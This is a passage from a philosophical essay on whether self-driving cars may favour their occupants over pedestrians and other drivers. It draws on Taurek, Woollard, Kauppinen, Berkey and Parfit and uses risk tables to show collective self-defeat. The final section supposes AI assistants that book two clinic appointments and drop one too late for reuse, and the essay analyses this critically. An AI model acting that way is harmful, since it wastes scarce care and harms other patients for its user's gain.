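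Better brakes would help, but they don't settle what a car should do when they fail. In that case, a car without ethics settings will still hit somebody, and its engineers may be able to predict whom.

Defenders of Ana's choice can also point out that people already buy large SUVs, which are safer than ordinary cars for the people inside them and more dangerous for the people they hit, and that few people think selling them is wrong. Berkey replies that perhaps we should be more troubled by SUVs. We usually praise companies for making products safer, because a safer product doesn't normally endanger anyone else. Vehicles can be an exception, and he doesn't think relative safety on the road should be for sale.

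Berkey's main concern is that self-driving cars will at first be a luxury. He asks us to imagine that people in self-driving cars have six-figure incomes, while people in ordinary cars earn less than average and die five times as often when the two kinds of car crash, mainly because the self-driving cars protect their own occupants. This would be hard to defend to a driver who couldn't afford the safer car.

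But Berkey would allow some preference for a car's own occupants. If a self-driving car cost no more than an ordinary one, people who still drove themselves would be choosing to impose extra risk on others, and the users of self-driving cars could fairly claim some priority over them. Pedestrians have a stronger claim, because they expose other people to almost no danger by walking. Berkey suggests that it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even if that is the only way to protect several passengers from very serious harm.

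### Killing and failing to save

The owner of the drug in Taurek's example lets five people die of an illness, whereas Ana's car would kill five people by running them over. Taurek's argument relied on none of the five having a claim on the drug, but the pedestrians have a claim on their own bodies.

Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* illustrates the difference with Bob, who has a deadly snakebite and must get to hospital. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and he can clear it in time only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped there. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it by parking his car in its way, but then he would reach the hospital too late. Victor dies in both versions if Bob saves himself. Most people think Bob may drive on in the second version but may not push the boulder in the first.

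Woollard explains this through the conditions for something to belong to a person. Bob's car wouldn't really belong to him if he had to let other people use it whenever they needed it more, nor would Victor's body belong to Victor if Bob could crush it whenever that was useful. This fits Taurek's example well, because a duty to hand over the drug would put the owner's property at the service of the five, whereas a car that runs over pedestrians destroys something that belongs to them.

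Woollard rejects the idea that the constraint against doing harm simply doesn't apply to self-driving cars. She discusses philosophers who think that autonomous machines are closer to natural disasters, which don't violate anyone's rights, than to human agents. She replies that we already treat an ordinary car as an extension of its driver. If a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to steer, we say that she hit him, even though she didn't move. We may have to decide, partly by convention, whose act it is when a self-driving car hits someone. But Woollard seems right not to exempt these cars from the constraint, because otherwise people could escape the duty not to kill by buying a machine to do it.

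So the carmaker can't defend the preference for Ana by saying that the car just kept going straight. Ana's choice of the setting doesn't justify the preference either, because her right to give her own medicine to whomever she likes doesn't let her authorise anyone to run over the pedestrians.

A human driver might still have some permission to save herself. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen describes Sherry, a careful driver who loses control of her car in a freak accident. The car is heading for Peter, who is sunbathing in a park, and she can avoid him only by steering into a ravine, which would probably kill her. Kauppinen leaves open whether she may let the car hit him. If the car were heading for the ravine instead, she would not be permitted to steer it into Peter to save herself.

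Now suppose a stranger can steer Sherry's car by remote control. Kauppinen thinks the stranger must send it into the ravine. Sherry isn't to blame for the accident, but she chose to drive, knowing it carries some risk to others, while Peter did nothing that carried a significant risk. Kauppinen puts the programmer of a self-driving car in the stranger's position. Even if Sherry may favour herself, the programmer isn't Sherry, so the car should by default direct the danger towards its user. Parfit made the same reply to Taurek about the drug, but here the favoured person's machine would do the killing.

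Because a careful user is only slightly responsible, Kauppinen suggests that the car might choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering the user and a 1/5 chance of endangering the sunbather. A human driver could hardly do this in an emergency, but a computer could do it easily.

Kauppinen also considers letting users choose in advance. Ana might say that she is only doing beforehand what Sherry may do at the wheel. He answers that morality might be too demanding if it required Sherry to accept almost certain death, but not if it required a buyer to accept a minute chance of dying. I don't think this settles the matter by itself, because when Ana buys the car, the chance that it will kill any particular pedestrian is also minute. The stronger point against her is that her journeys create the danger.

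That point depends on what the pedestrians did. In another of Kauppinen's cases, three drunk students race each other home and jump over a wall in front of a truck, whose driver can avoid them only by hitting a man on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks she must not hit him, even to save three people. If the five people in front of Ana's car had run into the road on a dare, the car might likewise be justified in saving her. But the reason would be their recklessness, not her status as its user, so the car should do the same for a stranger who had borrowed it.

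A car would struggle to tell reckless students from marathon runners who had followed a misleading sign. *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Lawlor 2021) proposes a rule that requires much less knowledge. The car should brake and stay on its course unless it can swerve without putting anyone else at risk. A person on the pavement should be safe there, even if the car could save more people by hitting her, and even if a freak wind had blown those people into the road. Under this rule the car couldn't mount the pavement to save Ana, however much she had paid for the car.

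Some cases are harder to classify. In one of Berkey's examples, a bus carrying 31 people has swerved into the wrong lane of a cliffside road, and a self-driving car with one passenger comes round the bend. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly try to swerve back, and the bus will then have a 90% chance of going over the cliff. If the car steers into the rock face, its passenger has a 10% chance of dying, but the bus will almost certainly be safe.

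The expected number of deaths is about 28 if the car stays in its lane and about 0.1, in the car, if it hits the rock face. Counting only deaths, Scheffler's multiplier, M, would have to be nearly 280 to justify staying. With an M of 5, the car should hit the rock face. This holds even if we treat staying as a case of failing to save, perhaps because the car has a right to be in its lane and would only be refusing to give way.

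Taurek's permission is easiest to defend when the car is not part of the danger. Suppose a runaway lorry is rolling towards the five pedestrians, and Ana's car could stop it by driving into its path, which would kill her. She is in Bob's position when the boulder is already moving. She may ride on, and the car may do as she wishes. If she is asleep, the car should drive on, for much the same reason that her assistant shouldn't give away her only medicine while she is unconscious.

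### If every car favours its passengers

When two self-driving cars are about to collide, each could favour its own passengers, whereas pedestrians have no car to protect them. The philosophers Todd Karhu and Tomi Francis studied these cars in a joint project, which Karhu presented at Stanford in November 2019. The notice for his talk, Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Todd Karhu* (2019), describes an "occupant-favoring" car as one that tends to reduce harm to its own passengers even when people in other vehicles will suffer greater harm. According to the notice, such cars will soon dominate an unregulated market. Karhu planned to discuss reasons for and against banning them, including that every passenger might be safer if nobody could use one than if everybody did.

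The notice gives no proof of this, and Karhu's profile at King's College London, *Dr Todd Karhu*, where he now teaches, doesn't mention a paper from the project. But we can see how it could be true with some invented numbers. Suppose each passenger has a risk of 10 when all cars are impartial. A car that favours its passenger cuts her risk by 1 and raises the risk of someone in another car by 2. If there are only two cars, Ana's risk is:

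| | The other car is impartial | The other car favours its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's car is impartial | 10 | 12 |
| Ana's car favours her | 9 | 11 |

Ana's risk is 1 lower if her car favours her, whatever the other car does. The other passenger can reason the same way, but if both cars favour their own passengers, each passenger has a risk of 11, compared with 10 if neither car does. The same thing happens with a million cars if each adds 2 to the risk of a different passenger.

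Parfit (1979) raised this problem in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* about parents and others who each put their own charges first, and developed the argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Under the definition that Adams (1989) quotes in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a theory is "directly collectively self-defeating" if everyone successfully following it would cause the aims it gives each person to be achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. A theory that tells each carmaker to keep its own passengers as safe as possible meets this definition for the cars in the table. A theory that gives everyone the same aim, such as minimising deaths, can't be self-defeating in this way.

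This argument judges the cars by what each is supposed to achieve for its own passenger, so someone who cares only about Ana can accept it. It doesn't assume that partiality is wrong. Parfit thought common-sense morality should change to deal with such cases. In his view, we should all do what would be better for everyone's children, and each of us should do our part at least when enough others will.

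Taurek's permission could have a similar result. Suppose many people each own a scarce drug that could save either one friend or five strangers, and each owner's friends are as likely as anyone to be among the five who need another owner's drug. If every owner favours a friend, each saves one person instead of five, and everybody's friends are more likely to die. Taurek only said that an owner *may* save his friend, so he could consistently advise the owners to agree on a different policy, as his islanders did about their ship. But without such an agreement, no owner would be obliged to follow that policy.

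A carmaker differs from a drug owner because it makes the same choice for every car it sells. If one company made all the cars, it would be choosing between a risk of 10 and a risk of 11 for its own customers. With several companies, each can attract buyers by protecting them at the expense of its rivals' customers. Berkey thinks that no company may be the first to sell a car that systematically puts its occupants first, but that if one does, the others are most likely permitted to follow. A ban on such cars is therefore appealing, because no company would lose customers by not selling them.

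A ban could still lead to more deaths if it put people off buying self-driving cars, as Bonnefon and colleagues feared. Bracanović imagines that ordinary cars cause 100 deaths a year, self-driving cars cause 50, and settings that minimise deaths would save another 25. If a rule requiring those settings delayed the cars by a year, 50 more people would die that year, and it would take two years of saving 25 to make up for them. A ten-year delay would take twenty years to make up for. Berkey is more hopeful, because companies could explain to customers that even an impartial self-driving car is much safer than the car they have now.

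### Who bears the added risk?

In the table, the people the cars endanger are also the people they protect. This isn't true of pedestrians who never use a car, or of drivers who can't afford a self-driving one.

Let *s* be the share of people who ride in cars that favour their passengers, and suppose the added risk now falls at random on the whole population. Each car adds 2, so everyone's risk rises by 2*s*. The cars also reduce their riders' risk by 1, so the riders' net change is 2*s* − 1.

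| Share with such cars | Change in riders' risk | Change in everyone else's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| 50% | 0 | +1 |
| 90% | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| 100% | +1 | – |

When only a tenth of people have cars that protect their own passengers, the riders are safer and everyone else is in more danger. The riders have no selfish reason to support a ban, so people who defend one have to appeal to fairness or to the total number of deaths. Once more than half of people have these cars, even the riders would be safer if nobody did, but any rider who gave hers up alone would be in more danger.

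It also matters how much the protection endangers other people. If each car raised someone else's risk by half as much as it lowered its passengers' risk, everyone would be safer when all cars favoured their passengers. If the two amounts were equal, universal use would leave everyone's risk unchanged. But if most of the added risk fell on the same pedestrians every day, passengers could keep their advantage even when they all had such cars.

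### Assistants that want the same appointment

AI assistants rarely have to kill anyone to help their users, so the duty not to harm matters less when they compete for appointments. The argument about collective self-defeat applies to them more directly.

Suppose 40 patients want one of 20 appointments at a clinic, and each patient has an assistant. Any given appointment has an 80% chance of turning out to suit the patient on the day. An assistant can improve these odds by booking two appointments and dropping one at the last minute, too late for the clinic to fill it. If each of the two has an independent 80% chance of suiting her, there is a 96% chance that at least one will. The assistants reach the booking page in random order, so Ana's chance of seeing a doctor is roughly:

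| | The other assistants book one | The other assistants book two |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant books one | 40% | 20% |
| Ana's assistant books two | 48% | 24% |

Ana does better with two bookings whatever the others do. But if every assistant books two, only ten patients get an appointment, and her chance of getting one falls from 40% to 24%. All the users are worse off, although each assistant has served its user loyally. Stockpiling medicine has the same effect if the spare boxes expire in people's cupboards while others need them.

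Now suppose each assistant books only one appointment and races to get it. The clinic sees the same number of patients however fast the software is. If only 20 of the 40 patients have assistants, those 20 might take every appointment, but their gain is exactly what the others lose. Parfit's argument gives these users no reason to stop, though the patients who can't afford an assistant have the same complaint as Berkey's drivers. If the others then buy assistants too, everyone is back to an even chance of getting an appointment but now pays for a subscription.

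A race can also make all users worse off without wasting any appointments, because speed rather than need decides who gets them. Suppose waiting would harm Ana, who has an ear infection, by 1 unit and her neighbour, who has an eye infection, by 3. If their assistants are equally fast, the average loss is 2 units. If both assistants always let the sicker person go first, the loss is only 1. Over many years, both people would do better under that rule, provided that each is the sicker one about half the time. If Ana only ever has minor complaints, she does better with a race, and her assistant would be favouring her at her neighbour's expense by racing.

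So a company can't justify an assistant's loyalty just by showing that each user gains from it when nobody else has a loyal assistant. It also has to consider what happens when all its users have the same assistant, and what happens to people who have none. If the problem is double booking, the company may not need to restrict its assistant before its rivals restrict theirs, because the clinic can refuse a second booking from the same patient.
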